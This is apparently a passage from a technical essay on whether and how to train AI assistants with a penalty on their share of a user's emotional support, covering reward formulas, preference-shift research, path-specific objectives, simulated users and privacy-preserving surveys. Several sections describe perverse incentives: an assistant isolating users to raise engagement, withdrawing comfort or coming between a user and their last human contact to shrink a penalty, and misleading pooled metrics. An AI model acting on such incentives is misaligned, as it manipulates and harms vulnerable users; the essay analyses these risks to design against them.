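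An assistant's share of a user's emotional support may be high because the user has no one better to turn to. This may be true of a carer who can't leave the house, or a widower who has outlived his friends. Because they have so little support, a comforting conversation may be worth more to them than to other users. It seems wrong to take that away in the hope that they will find friends, when they may have been looking for years.

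Some findings support this objection. Non-binary users of Character.AI used it less intensively than others but were more likely to use it mainly for companionship. The researchers suggest that people in marginalized groups may seek emotional connection from chatbots when they lack support offline, although they did not ask whether these users' families were hostile. The UBC researchers caution that their results may not apply to isolated people. UBC quotes the study's senior author, the psychologist Elizabeth Dunn, as saying that students have many opportunities to meet others and that AI companions might be valuable to people with fewer. The chatbot in the study appeared to ease negative mood, and the researchers stress that they did not find it made anyone lonelier.

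Other findings cast doubt on whether chatbots compensate well. If they did, having a small social network should be less closely tied to low well-being among people who use chatbots for companionship. The Character.AI study found no evidence of this. The link was about as strong for those people as for everyone else. This is weak evidence against the objection, though, because the unhappiest isolated users may be the most likely to seek companionship from a chatbot. They could be better off than they would be without it and still look no better off than other isolated users.

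Ibrahim and colleagues found that the effects of flattery on their main outcomes did not depend on the strength of a participant's social network, so isolated people were neither more vulnerable to it nor protected from it. If Ben has one cousin who might become a confidant, an assistant that makes the cousin seem slow to understand could do him real harm. That is a reason to give Ben a less flattering assistant, which he could still talk to just as often.

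The objection is also less decisive if Ben could get support from people he hasn't met. In the UBC trial, texting with a stranger was enough to reduce loneliness. Ben might be able to turn to a group for gay men in his new town, or an online one if there is none nearby, instead of relying on his hostile brother or the assistant. Finding such a group is harder than texting a partner provided by researchers, and some people are too frightened, ill or closely watched to try. An assistant could help Ben search while continuing to comfort him.

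No trial has randomly given isolated people an assistant and followed them for long enough to see whether they make friends. The trials described here lasted four weeks at most. Over a year, the assistant might give Ben the confidence to meet people, or it might make his evenings bearable enough that he stops trying. In the first case his high share would later fall, while in the second it would be a sign of displacement, even though he had no friends when he started.

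Until someone runs such a trial, developers have little reason to treat a high share as harmful in itself. A share that rises because a person is confiding in others less often is much more worrying. If Ana began to confide in people half as often and in the assistant three times as often, it would be reasonable to suspect that the assistant was displacing them, and someone should at least ask her what had changed. Ben's share is 100 percent, but his case is different because he has no supportive conversations with people left to lose. The assistant should keep comforting him and help him look for someone else to talk to.

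## How would the share enter a training objective?

The simple penalty *R* − *λS* costs the assistant something whenever it comforts Ana, although her share gives nobody much reason to worry. A developer could spare users like her by penalizing only the part of the share above a threshold, *τ*. Training would then push up

*R* − *λ* max(0, *S* − *τ*)

As before, *R* is the ordinary reward, *S* is the assistant's share and *λ* is the weight on the penalty. max(0, *S* − *τ*) is the amount by which the share exceeds the threshold *τ*, or zero if it doesn't. With *τ* at 50 percent and *λ* at 5, the assistant receives no penalty for Ana's 20 percent share and a penalty of 5 × 0.3, or 1.5 points, for Ben's 80 percent share.

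*AI Empathy Erodes Cognitive Autonomy in Younger Users* (2026) proposes a penalty of the same shape on the similarity between the emotional tone of a reply and that of the user's message. It suggests a weight of 0.1 and a threshold of 0.3 as a theoretical starting point. Because the penalty stops at the threshold, it does not train the model to go further and oppose the user's feelings. Likewise, a penalty that stopped at 50 percent would not train the assistant to reduce its share of Ben's support to zero.

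### Setting a limit

Under a constraint, training maximizes the average of *R* while keeping the average share at or below *τ*. The developer chooses the limit, and training finds the weight. After each round, it measures the average share *S̄* and updates

*λ* ← max(0, *λ* + *η*(*S̄* − *τ*))

where *η* sets the size of the step. If the limit is 50 percent, the average share is 60 percent and *η* is 2, then *λ* rises by 0.2. It keeps rising until the average meets the limit and shrinks when the average is below it. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) describes this as the standard rule for training language models under constraints.

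Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, used the method to make a language model more helpful while limiting harmful replies. They trained one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, then adjusted *λ* during training. After three rounds, human evaluators found the model more helpful and less harmful. The researchers wanted every reply to be harmless, but reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, so they limited average harm instead.

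Limiting the average support share would work badly. Ana's 20 percent and Ben's 80 percent average 50 percent, so the assistant would meet the limit even if Ben's share never fell. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a simpler method that fixes *λ* and applies the penalty only when a batch's average cost exceeds the limit, but it has the same problem. A developer could instead limit the average excess over 50 percent. Ana's excess is 0 and Ben's is 30 points, so the average is 15 points, and well-supported users could no longer cancel out users like Ben.

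### What one conversation changes

The assistant can lower the share by having fewer supportive conversations with the user or by getting the user to have more with people. Calculus gives the approximate effect of each. One more conversation with the assistant raises *S* by about *H*/(*A* + *H*)², and one more with a person lowers it by about *A*/(*A* + *H*)². The exact figures for Ana and Ben are:

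| User | Share now | One fewer with the assistant | One more with a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5/25 = 20% | 4/24 = 16.7% | 5/26 = 19.2% |
| Ben | 8/10 = 80% | 7/9 = 77.8% | 8/11 = 72.7% |

For Ana, having one fewer conversation with the assistant lowers the share about four times as much as having one more with a friend. For Ben, having one more conversation with a person lowers it about three times as much as having one fewer with the assistant. A penalty without a threshold would therefore favour withdrawing from users who have plenty of human support and helping users who have little to find more.

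At a share of 50 percent, where *A* equals *H*, one more conversation with a person lowers the share about as much as one fewer with the assistant. Above 50 percent, the extra conversation with a person lowers it more. This is a good reason to set *τ* at 50 percent or higher, so that the penalty applies only to users in that range.

Even so, the assistant can cut its own conversations short much more easily than it can get Ben and his brother to talk on the phone. A call lowers the share by 7.3 points and a withdrawn conversation lowers it by 2.2. If Ben follows fewer than about 3 in 10 suggestions to call, one withdrawn conversation lowers the share more than one suggestion does on average.

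Withdrawing from Ben also lowers the ordinary reward, which protects him. If each comforting conversation adds *v* points to *R*, dropping one of Ben's raises the total reward only if *λ* is more than 45 times *v*. A suggestion that doesn't make the assistant less useful raises the total at any positive *λ*, as long as it sometimes works. A developer could therefore try to choose a *λ* large enough to encourage suggestions but too small to make withdrawal worthwhile.

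No single weight would do this for everyone. If someone has three supportive conversations a month, two of them with the assistant, the assistant's share is 67 percent. One fewer with the assistant lowers the share to 50 percent, so withdrawing raises the objective once *λ* is more than 6 times *v*. The constraint is riskier than a fixed penalty with a modest weight, because *λ* keeps rising for as long as users exceed the limit. If they can't find anyone else to talk to, the weight will eventually be large enough to make the assistant withdraw.

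### When nobody else gives support

In the version of Ben's story where his brother's calls give him no support, *H* is zero, so comforting him less often would leave the assistant's share at 100 percent and the penalty unchanged. If the assistant stopped altogether, the share would be 0/0. If the developer's software records that as zero, the whole penalty disappears. With a threshold of 50 percent and a *λ* of 5, the assistant would then gain 2.5 points by stopping.

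Exempting users with no human support would create a different problem, because it would give the assistant a reason to come between a user and their last source of human support. In the original story, Ben gets support from his brother twice a month, and the assistant loses 1.5 points for its 80 percent share. If those conversations stopped, Ben would become exempt and the penalty would disappear.

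A better rule is to count the share as 100 percent whenever *H* is zero, even if *A* is zero too. Withdrawing would then not reduce the assistant's penalty, which would fall only if Ben began to get support from a person. The first such conversation would bring the share down to 8/9, or 89 percent. The rule wrongly assigns a share of 100 percent to users who needed no comfort during an uneventful month, so the developer should apply it only to users who have recently sought comfort from the assistant.

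### Comparing the share with a baseline

These formulas penalize the level of the share, but a developer could instead penalize the change since the user arrived. The share is zero on the day someone first opens the assistant, so the baseline would have to come from a later period, such as the first full month. If the assistant's share of Ana's support was 20 percent in January, her first full month, and 60 percent in June, the penalty would apply to the 40-point increase. If its share of Ben's support was 80 percent in his first full month and stayed there, there would be no penalty.

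This baseline penalizes the assistant for changes it didn't cause. Suppose Ana's sister, who provides 14 of her 20 supportive conversations with people, emigrates and stops calling. The assistant's share rises from 20 to 45 percent although its behavior hasn't changed. The baseline also rewards an assistant for getting a large share in the first month, because the share will then rise less in later months.

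Another option is to compare the share with what it would have been without the assistant. Taken literally, this achieves nothing, because without the assistant its share would always be zero. The comparison makes sense only if it concerns the support from people. If *H*₀ is again the number of supportive conversations with people without the assistant, the part of the share that comes from displacement is

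*A*/(*A* + *H*) − *A*/(*A* + *H*₀)

The table compares the three measures, without a threshold. It assumes that Ben's share was 80 percent in his first month.

| Case | *H*₀ | Level | Rise since first month | Part due to displacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben, who lost no human support | 2 | 80% | 0 points | 0 points |
| Ben, who lost eight conversations with people | 10 | 80% | 0 points | 36 points |
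| Ana in June, confiding in her friends less because of the assistant | 20 | 60% | 40 points | 17 points |
| Ana after her sister emigrates | 6 | 45% | 25 points | 0 points |

Only the last column distinguishes displacement from the other cases. But it depends on *H*₀, which a developer could estimate only as an average for a group, so the developer couldn't tell which case applied to Ben.

Research on side effects, meaning unintended changes an AI agent makes while pursuing a goal, has had a similar problem with baselines. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) identifies two bad incentives that a poor choice of baseline can create: interference, in which the agent prevents changes it didn't cause, and offsetting, in which it undoes the effects of its own work to return to the baseline. An assistant penalized for any difference from the baseline could lose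 points when Ana made new friends by herself, or when it helped Ben make one. The penalty should therefore count only rises in the share.

### Penalizing changes in what people want

The closest experiments concern recommender systems, which choose the posts or videos a person sees. A recommender trained to maximize engagement over a long period can increase it by changing its users' tastes to make them easier to satisfy. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues tried to train a recommender that would not change tastes in this way.

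They first trained a model on records of what users had seen and chosen, so that it could predict how preferences would change under a new recommender. They then defined two baselines, the user's initial preferences and the preferences that would follow a "natural" shift, which they approximated as the shift under random recommendations. The new reward added up how engaging an item was to the user now and how engaging it would have been under each baseline. A recommender could no longer score well by recommending only items that users liked because of its earlier recommendations.

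All the users were simulated. When training had access to the users' true behaviour, the penalty lowered engagement by about 30 percent, from 7.49 to 5.28, and raised the sum of the three scores from 6.33 to 16.05. The higher sum is unsurprising, since the penalized recommender was trained on it, but preferences did stay closer to both baselines.

The method still worked when the recommender trained on the learned model of users, with a true sum of 15.52 compared with 3.36 without the penalty. However, the learned model overestimated the unpenalized recommender's sum at 7.17, more than double the true figure. The researchers also designed the simulation so that the recommender would benefit from manipulation, and they caution that real users are more complicated.

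A developer who wanted to do the same for friendships would have less data to work with. A recommender's records include both what it showed people and what they chose, but an assistant's records don't include whom Ana rang afterwards. The random baseline wouldn't work well either, because random replies wouldn't comfort anyone. A neutral assistant would be a better comparison.

### Removing the reward for isolating someone

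In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) remove the reward for influencing "delicate" parts of an agent's environment rather than adding a penalty for it. A part is delicate if designers would struggle to specify what they want for it and deliberate interference could easily do harm. Their main example is a person's preferences, but friendships also fit the definition.

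With a path-specific objective, the developer chooses a default way for the agent to behave and forecasts how the delicate part would develop under it. The developer then calculates the agent's reward as if that forecast had come true, whatever the agent actually does. Suppose an assistant earns reward for return visits, and Ana visits more often when she sees less of her friends. Ordinary training would reward the assistant for keeping her from them. Under the path-specific objective, the developer would calculate her visits as if she still had the forecast 20 supportive conversations a month with people, so isolating her would not increase the assistant's reward.

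Farquhar and his co-authors prove that an agent trained this way has no incentive to control the delicate part. They illustrate this with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person blocks the short path, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes them and earns 10 points. The path-specific agent takes the long way round and earns 1 point, although it will use the short path if the person is already in the river by accident.

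They also tested the method on a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. It slowed the drift in users' preferences with little loss of accuracy, but didn't stop it, because the simulated users grew to like whatever they saw, even when the recommendations were random. The proof covers only what an agent has an incentive to do, so harm can still occur as a side effect. For example, Ana may stop ringing her friends because she already feels better, even though the assistant gains nothing from it.

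The method would backfire if the developer applied it to the share penalty itself. With *H* fixed at its forecast value, helping Ben make a friend would no longer lower the share, so the assistant could reduce the penalty only by comforting Ben less. The method is better suited to the ordinary reward, where it could remove the incentive to isolate people.

This method would also be hard to apply. Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments can't identify these effects more than one step ahead without further assumptions. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) adds that it is often unclear how to draw the causal diagram that such methods depend on. Ana's mood, for instance, affects both how useful she finds the assistant and whether she calls her sister. A developer would have to decide whether to treat her mood as delicate. If they did, the assistant would get no credit for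 improving it and wouldn't be much comfort to her.

Later theoretical work extended the idea and found more problems with it. *Human Control* (2023) shows that an older proposal for agents that prepare for shutdown without trying to influence whether it happens is a special case of a path-specific objective. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) compared eight objectives for systems whose users' preferences change. Each either risked encouraging unwanted influence or was too cautious to be practical.

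The 2024 paper groups the two 2022 methods together because both judge a system by the preferences people would have had without its influence. One weakness of these methods is that they don't aim to help people do better than they would have done anyway. Ben needs that kind of improvement if he would have stayed lonely without help. The 2024 paper's own proposal allows influence only if the person would prefer the result to having no AI, under both their old preferences and any they might come to have. In some of the paper's examples, only an AI that did nothing passed this test.

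### Effects that take months

Suppose the assistant writes ten replies in each of Ben's eight conversations a month. After six months there are 480 replies but only one share to judge them by. If training divided a penalty of 1.5 points equally, each reply would lose about 0.003 points, and a reply that urged Ben to ring an old friend would lose as much as one that flattered him. Researchers call the problem of working out how much each reply contributed to the result the credit-assignment problem.

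The share is also noisy. If Ben's brother goes on holiday and misses one of their two calls, the share rises from 80 to 89 percent. A developer would need results from many users to pick out the effect of the assistant's behaviour, and by the time it had them, a newer model might have replaced the one it was studying.

In *Position*, an argument for training assistants for long-term well-being, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) describe three ways to deal with delayed outcomes, each needing more resources than the last. The first is to score each reply for qualities that psychologists associate with well-being, such as inviting the user to see another person's point of view. The second is to train a model to predict the eventual outcome from part of a conversation, and use its predictions as a reward. The third is to follow up with people and compare whole conversations by how things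 turned out. They suggest asking volunteers days or weeks later, using the answers at first only to evaluate the assistant, and then in training once researchers have validated them.

*EUDAIMONIA* (2026) includes an inexpensive test that gives developers immediate results. When a user seems lonely, dependent on the AI or in conflict with friends or family, a language model checks whether the assistant presents itself as a replacement for people, encourages withdrawal or consistently takes the user's side. Like OpenAI's tests, it covers only the assistant's replies. It also exempts the assistant if the user explicitly asked it to play a companion or best friend, and some of the people with the highest shares may use it that way.

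A prediction model could track the share more closely if volunteers reported each month whom they had confided in. But it might learn to recognize isolated people instead of replies that isolate people. Lonely users probably write differently from others, so the assistant would answer them differently, and the model would treat those answers as harmful even if they had done no harm. The developer could reduce this problem by randomly assigning volunteers to different versions of the assistant.

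Training on outcomes over months is also risky. Carroll and colleagues (2024) explain that a longer horizon lets a system learn about harms that appear late, but also gives it time to discover more ways of influencing people. *MONA* (2025) proposes a way to limit this influence. The agent learns only from the immediate results of each action and the approval of an overseer, who is supposed to consider the long term. The paper proves that such an agent, unlike an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent, has no incentive to control later states. An assistant trained this way would have no incentive to reshape Ana's social life over six months, but its replies would be only as good as the overseer's guesses about which ones help people keep their friends.

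### Simulated users with invented friends

Simulated users would avoid the wait, since a computer can run six months of conversations in minutes. But the developer would have to invent the users' friends. *CoMPASS* (2026) uses simulated users to test how chatbots respond to people who grow attached to them. It instructs a dependent user to defer to the chatbot on minor matters at first, then to say that it gives better guidance than the people in their life, and towards the end to express reluctance to seek help elsewhere. This is a reasonable way to test a chatbot's replies, but it can't show whether those replies would make a real person dependent, because the instructions already make the simulated user dependent.

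The details invented for the simulation would determine what the assistant learned. If the simulated Ben followed half of the assistant's suggestions to call someone, the assistant would learn to make more of them. It could instead learn to withdraw its own support if he followed only a tenth and the penalty were weighted heavily enough. Nobody knows which rate is closer to the real Ben's.

Simulating the friends as separate language-model agents doesn't remove the problem. *Learning to Make Friends* (2025) has such agents interact on a simulated social network, with rewards for replying to one another and for receiving emotional support. Agents rewarded for seeking social ties may well form them, but this is poor evidence of how long a shy man in a new town would take to make friends.

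Researchers can do better when they have records of real behaviour. *Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory* (2026) fits its simulated viewers to data from real users' sessions, first to their average behaviour and then to each individual's. A video app records those sessions automatically, but the assistant's developer has no comparable record of Ben's calls to his brother. The developer would first need a study that followed real people's friendships over time.

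### The nearest trained system

There is still no published system trained on a support share. The nearest is by Manir and Oates (2026), in *Care-Conditioned Neuromodulation for Autonomy-Preserving Supportive Dialogue Agents*, who penalized replies that seemed likely to encourage dependence. Their score for a reply was

1.00 × autonomy − 1.00 × dependency − 1.25 × coercion + 0.35 × supportiveness

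Four small language models scored each reply on these qualities. The researchers used the score in two ways with a model of 1.5 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. In the first, the model produced five candidate replies and the system sent the highest-scoring one. In the second, they trained the model on pairs of replies to prefer the higher-scoring one. The data were 2,000 synthetic conversations about problems such as constant reassurance-seeking and overprotection.

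| Quality | Ordinary fine-tuning | Choosing among candidates | Training on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 3.791 | 3.811 | 3.793 |
| Dependency | 2.327 | 2.301 | 2.299 |
| Coercion | 2.053 | 1.891 | 1.931 |
| Supportiveness | 3.615 | 3.615 | 3.608 |

The overall score rose by 0.25 when the system chose among candidates and by 0.18 when the model trained on the score. Dependency hardly changed. Its fall of 0.026 accounts for about a tenth of the 0.25 gain, and most of the rest comes from less coercive replies. Supportiveness stayed almost the same, which is encouraging because a penalty on dependence could easily have made the assistant colder.

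The automatic raters that chose the replies also graded them, so independent judgements matter more. The only human annotator preferred the new system's reply in 14 of 24 cases, which could easily be chance. Manir and Oates call this human evaluation a pilot. Their system rates dependency from the conversation text and a description of the user's state, such as their goals and vulnerability, so it doesn't measure a support share.

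## How could support from people be estimated without surveillance?

To calculate the assistant's share of Ben's support, a developer needs *H*, the number of supportive conversations he has with people. The developer's logs don't contain *H*, but a rough monthly count is enough. The developer doesn't need to know that Ben has a brother, what they talk about or where they meet.

Suppose a monthly survey asks users how many supportive conversations they had with people, and the possible answers are none, 1–2, 3–5, 6–10, or more than 10. Ana had 5 with the assistant and ticks "more than 10", so the assistant's share of her support is at most 5/16, or 31 percent. Ben had 8 with the assistant and ticks "1–2", so its share of his support is between 80 and 89 percent. The developer can tell which of them is over a 50 percent threshold without knowing either exact share. The developer would be unsure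 only about users whose possible range includes 50 percent, such as someone with 8 assistant conversations who ticks "6–10" and whose share is between 44 and 57 percent.

The number could come from five places.

| Route | What the developer learns | Main source of error | Does it work for one user? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short voluntary survey | A rough monthly count | Memory, embarrassment, people who don't answer | Yes, if that user answers |
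| Panel asked several times a day | Frequent reports from volunteers | A small, unusual sample | Only for panel members |
| Computation on the user's device | One number, if well designed | Calls and texts aren't the same as comfort | Yes |
| Inference from chats | Other people's names, relationships and troubles | Users mention only some of their conversations | Yes, but badly |
| National survey figures | Nothing about the user | People differ from the average | No |

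### Asking users

A developer could ask users a monthly question that they are free to skip. This would collect very little information, and only from people who choose to answer. The developer could adapt questions that researchers already have, though these have the weaknesses of memory and wording described earlier. The question should appear in a separate form, because an assistant that asked it in conversation could influence the answer.

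Anthropic has run a survey of roughly this kind. According to Anews' *Intentional Claude users report higher well-being, Anthropic study finds* (2026), it questioned 2,192 Claude users in March 2026 and 624 of them again in September. It compared their answers with how much they used Claude and found almost no relationship between well-being and time spent or number of conversations. On relationships, HuffPost Greece's *Οι νέοι νιώθουν λιγότερο ικανοί μέσα σε έξι μήνες* (2026) reports that 48 percent of participants saw no change, 10 percent had used AI to work through their feelings, 8 percent had used it to prepare for difficult conversations, and 4 percent said it replaced some human contact.

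The study shows that a company can match volunteers' answers to their use of its product. But the 4 percent figure is no substitute for *H*, because someone who says that AI replaces "some" human contact may have skipped one phone call or stopped seeing everyone they know.

A panel would give better counts. In a method called experience sampling, volunteers answer a few questions on their phones several times a day. Ana is much less likely to forget that someone comforted her in the afternoon if she is asked that evening than if she is asked at the end of the month. But few people would put up with this for long, and those who would may be unusually organized or lonely. The questions could also change behavior, since a man who reports three times a day that he has spoken to nobody may decide to call someone.

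The panel's best use is probably to correct the monthly survey. If its members report four supportive conversations day by day for every three they remember at the end of the month, the developer could multiply everyone's monthly answer by 4/3. This correction can be right on average but wrong for people who have the fewest conversations to forget. If Ana remembers 15 of her 20 conversations, it gives the right number. If Ben remembers both of his, it raises his count to 2.7 and lowers the estimate of the assistant's share of his support from 80 to 75 percent.

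### Counting on the user's device

Ben's phone could work out the share and send the developer only the result. But its record of his calls and messages isn't enough to estimate *H* without asking him. The record doesn't show whether a call to his brother was comforting or an argument about their mother's house, and software would have to listen to the call to find out. The record also leaves out every conversation in person.

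Keeping the data on the phone helps by limiting who sees them, but the software would still examine what Ben's brother wrote to him. A private tally would be less intrusive. Ben taps a button after a helpful conversation with someone, the developer's server sends the phone the number of supportive conversations he had with the assistant, and the phone calculates the assistant's share. This is still a survey, though a better-timed one, and it depends on Ben remembering to tap.

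Some research software already processes chats locally. The supplement to *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being*, the Character.AI study, describes a browser extension the researchers wrote to export participants' conversations on their own computers. Participants could remove sensitive passages before uploading the file. They still handed over chat histories because the researchers wanted to study the text. A developer who wants to know only the assistant's share of a user's emotional support would have no reason to collect the text.

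### Reading chats for friends' names

The easiest method is to have a language model search Ana's chats for the people she mentions and estimate how often they support her. She typed the information herself, and the assistant has to process it anyway to reply, so a developer might argue that searching it again collects no more information from her.

But Ana mentioned her sister to get advice about a quarrel, not to help a company record how often they talk. *Who are you?* (2026), a study of AI systems that imitate a particular person, describes what the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum calls contextual integrity. People share information with the expectations of a particular setting in mind, and sharing it there is not consent to its use elsewhere. If Ben tells the assistant that he has spoken to nobody all week, it can respond to that in the conversation. But searching a year of his messages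 to build a profile of his friendships is surveillance, even if it is meant to help him.

Ana's sister has an even stronger complaint, because she never agreed to anything. The system in *Who are you?* drew on one person's message archive, which involved 2,949 other people who had not explicitly consented. *IDP-Bench* (2026) uses the term "interdependent privacy" for situations in which one person's privacy depends on what others share. Its example is the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained data about the Facebook friends of people who had answered a survey. Ana's phone call was about her sister's divorce. She can consent to sharing her own feelings about the call, but not details of the divorce.

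Removing names would protect privacy only a little. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, studied complete ChatGPT histories donated by 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. About a third of the 1.24 million messages contained personal information. The researchers then removed messages in which users explicitly described their age, gender, religion or similar traits, and used a language model to predict the users' country, gender and age group from the rest. It predicted country and gender well and age group less well.

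The model made more errors for some groups than for others. It classified half of the women as men, partly because it associated technical topics with men, and it placed nobody aged 45 or over in the right age group. A model that estimated how much support people have would probably make similar errors. It might classify a widower as lonely and a student as not lonely, which would make the penalty depend on stereotypes.

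Even a model without stereotypes could base its estimate only on what users mention, and Ana may mention so few of her conversations with people that she looks isolated. Users who learned about the practice might also stop mentioning their friends, which would raise the assistant's estimated share of their support.

### Starting from national figures

A national survey could supply a prior, which is the developer's estimate before learning anything about a particular user. If adults average 12 supportive conversations a month with people, the assistant's estimated share would be 5/17, or 29 percent, for Ana and 8/20, or 40 percent, for Ben. Neither user has to reveal anything, but Ben now appears to be under the 50 percent threshold.

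Giving everyone the same *H* also defeats the purpose of a share. Users would then differ only in how often they seek comfort from the assistant, so the developer would be penalizing that, much as if it had penalized hours of use. Most existing surveys count confidants rather than conversations, so someone would first have to collect data on conversations.

A prior is more useful when combined with a user's own answer. If the developer averaged Ben's answer of 2 with the national figure of 12, it would estimate his human support at 7 and the assistant's share at 8/15, or 53 percent. Averaging reduces the damage from a careless answer, but it also makes an isolated person who answers accurately look less isolated.

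### Randomized response

Some users will not want to tell a company that they confided in nobody. Stanley Warner, in *Randomized Response* (1965), proposed a way for people to answer sensitive questions without revealing the truth about themselves. In his version, the respondent spins a pointer that the interviewer can't see, and the result determines what they report. The interviewer never learns whether a particular answer is true but knows how often answers are true overall.

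A phone could do the same with the question "did you confide in a person this week?". With probability 0.75 it sends Ben's true answer, and otherwise it sends the opposite. Let *π* be the proportion of users who really confided in someone, and *y* the proportion of "yes" answers the developer receives. A "yes" comes either from someone who confided and whose answer the phone left alone, or from someone who didn't and whose answer it reversed:

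*y* = 0.75*π* + 0.25(1 − *π*) = 0.25 + 0.5*π*

Solving for *π* gives the corrected estimate:

*π* ≈ (*y* − 0.25) / 0.5 = 2*y* − 0.5

If 60 percent of users confided in someone, the developer should receive about 55 percent "yes" answers, and 2 × 0.55 − 0.5 gives back 0.6. The standard error, which measures how far the estimate typically falls from the truth by chance, is twice that of *y*, because the formula doubles *y*. With *n* answers it is

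2 × √(0.55 × 0.45 / *n*)

For 10,000 answers, the standard error is 0.00995, or about 1 percentage point. An ordinary survey in which everyone told the truth would have one of about half a point, so the developer needs roughly four times as many answers to get the same precision with the added noise.

The noise could still make the survey more accurate, because people sometimes lie in ordinary surveys. Suppose that 60 percent of users confided in someone, and that a tenth of the rest would falsely say they had. An ordinary survey would then give a figure of about 64 percent, and collecting more answers would not correct it. Randomized response would be off by about 1 point with 10,000 answers, provided that users believe in the protection and answer truthfully. Warner assumed the same in his comparisons, and he thought experiments were needed to find out whether people would cooperate. Users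 may well doubt a company's promise that its app reverses answers at random.

### Why the noise rules out a reward for each user

With a single answer, the standard error is about 100 percentage points. The formula turns one "yes" into an estimate of 150 percent and one "no" into −50 percent. Neither figure can describe Ben, and both are useful only when averaged with many other answers. If the assistant's reward depended on Ben's answer, the assistant would lose points by chance in a quarter of the weeks when he did confide in someone.

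Differential privacy measures how much protection such noise gives. For answers like these, it requires that any given report be at most *e*^*ε* times as likely under one true answer as under the other, so a smaller *ε* means stronger protection. Here a "yes" is three times as likely from someone who confided in a person (0.75) as from someone who didn't (0.25). *A Comprehensive Survey on Local Differential Privacy Toward Data Statistics and Analysis* (2020) gives the general formula, *ε* = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability of a true answer. With *p* at 0.75, *ε* is ln 3, or about 1.1.

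The protection is partial, because a developer can still make a guess about Ben. If it knows that 60 percent of users confided in someone, it would put the chance that Ben did at 82 percent after a "yes" and 33 percent after a "no". Those estimates are too uncertain to justify rewarding or penalizing the assistant for how it treated him.

The developer could ask Ben every week and average the results, but each new answer weakens the protection because the values of *ε* add up. After four weeks, the limit would have grown from 3 to 81. If Ben confided in someone in 60 percent of weeks, a year of answers would still leave a standard error of about 14 percentage points, and by then the formal guarantee would be worthless. Any method that gave an accurate figure for Ben alone would reveal his situation.

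Noisy answers can still be used to compare large groups. A developer could randomly assign 10,000 users to each of two versions of the assistant and compare the share in each group who confided in a person. The standard error of the difference would be about 1.4 percentage points. The developer could use the result to choose between versions, or to check a trained model before release, without knowing which users had nobody to talk to. This kind of noise has already worked at scale. *An Economic Analysis of Privacy Protection and Statistical Accuracy as Social Choices* (2018) describes how Google's Chrome browser used a form of randomized response to detect security problems.

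### Two averages for Ana and Ben

The weekly question measures how many people confide in someone, but not the assistant's share of their support. To estimate that share, the developer would need phones to send counts of conversations. Each phone could hide its count by adding a random number. If the app capped counts at 30 a month, the random number would need a standard deviation of about 39 to give the same protection as before. Ana's count of 20 might reach the developer as −15 or 50. Over 10,000 users, the errors would largely cancel, and the average would be accurate to about 0.4 conversations.

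Averaging counts gives a pooled share, which is the assistant's supportive conversations divided by all of the users' supportive conversations. For Ana and Ben this is (5 + 8) / (25 + 10) = 13/35, or 37 percent, while the mean of their two shares is 50 percent. The figures differ because the pooled share gives equal weight to each conversation rather than each person, so Ana counts for more because she has more conversations.

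Neither figure describes Ana or Ben. The pooled share can also move in the wrong direction, for example if Ana has a difficult month and talks to everyone more while Ben talks to everyone less.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5/25 = 20% | 12/50 = 24% |
| Ben | 8/10 = 80% | 5/6 = 83% |
| Mean of the two shares | 50% | 54% |
| Pooled share | 13/35 = 37% | 17/56 = 30% |

The assistant's share has risen for both of them, but the pooled share has fallen by 7 points because Ana now accounts for far more of the conversations. A company that published only the pooled share could report an improvement.

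Unfortunately, the noise distorts the mean more than the pooled share. The pooled share needs only totals, in which the random numbers cancel out, whereas the mean requires dividing by each user's count. If the noise changes Ben's count from 2 to −7, the assistant's share of his support comes out at 800 percent.

A better design is for each user's phone to calculate the exact share and report only whether it is over 50 percent. The phone would reverse that answer a quarter of the time, as before. From 10,000 answers, the developer could estimate the proportion of users who, like Ben, are over the limit to within about 1 percentage point, without learning who they are. However many conversations people like Ana had, they could no longer hide people like Ben in the estimate.

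### People who don't answer

Noise protects those who answer but does nothing about those who don't. In the Character.AI study, about a fifth of the participants donated chat histories, and the supplement's regression table shows that those who used the service more intensively were less likely to do so. Each additional point on the intensity score went with about 43 percent lower odds of donating, after adjustment for the other factors in the model. (The supplement's running text describes donors as the more intensive users, but the table and its caption both show the reverse.)

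The other differences are mixed. People who disclosed more about themselves to chatbots were more likely to donate, as were people with lower well-being. Volunteers are therefore not always people who are doing well.

The researchers tried to correct for these differences with a Heckman selection model, which first estimates each person's chance of taking part and then adjusts the results. Their equation for that chance included age, gender, relationship status and how long people had used the service, but not intensity, self-disclosure or well-being, so the correction may have missed much of the difference between donors and everyone else.

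The same problem could badly distort an estimate of the support share. If half of all users are like Ana and half like Ben, and 60 percent of the Anas but only 30 percent of the Bens answer the survey, the mean share among respondents would be 40 percent, although the true figure is 50. A larger survey would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

The developer knows how often every user seeks comfort from the assistant, including those who ignore the survey, so it can see that users with eight such conversations a month answer half as often as users with five. Doubling the weight of the eight-a-month users' answers would bring the estimate back to 50 percent. But this assumes that the eight-a-month users who answer resemble those who don't. If people with nobody to confide in skip the question because it is painful, the developer won't be able to tell from the logs.

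An honest audit would therefore publish a range as well as an estimate. If 60 percent of users answer and 30 percent of those are over the limit, then at least 18 percent of all users are over it. If everyone who didn't answer is also over it, the figure is 58 percent. A range this wide is a good reason to spend money on getting more people to answer.

When a user doesn't answer, the training software must not record that as zero human support. It would be safer to train on the ordinary reward for that user.

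### What Anthropic's aggregate analysis can see

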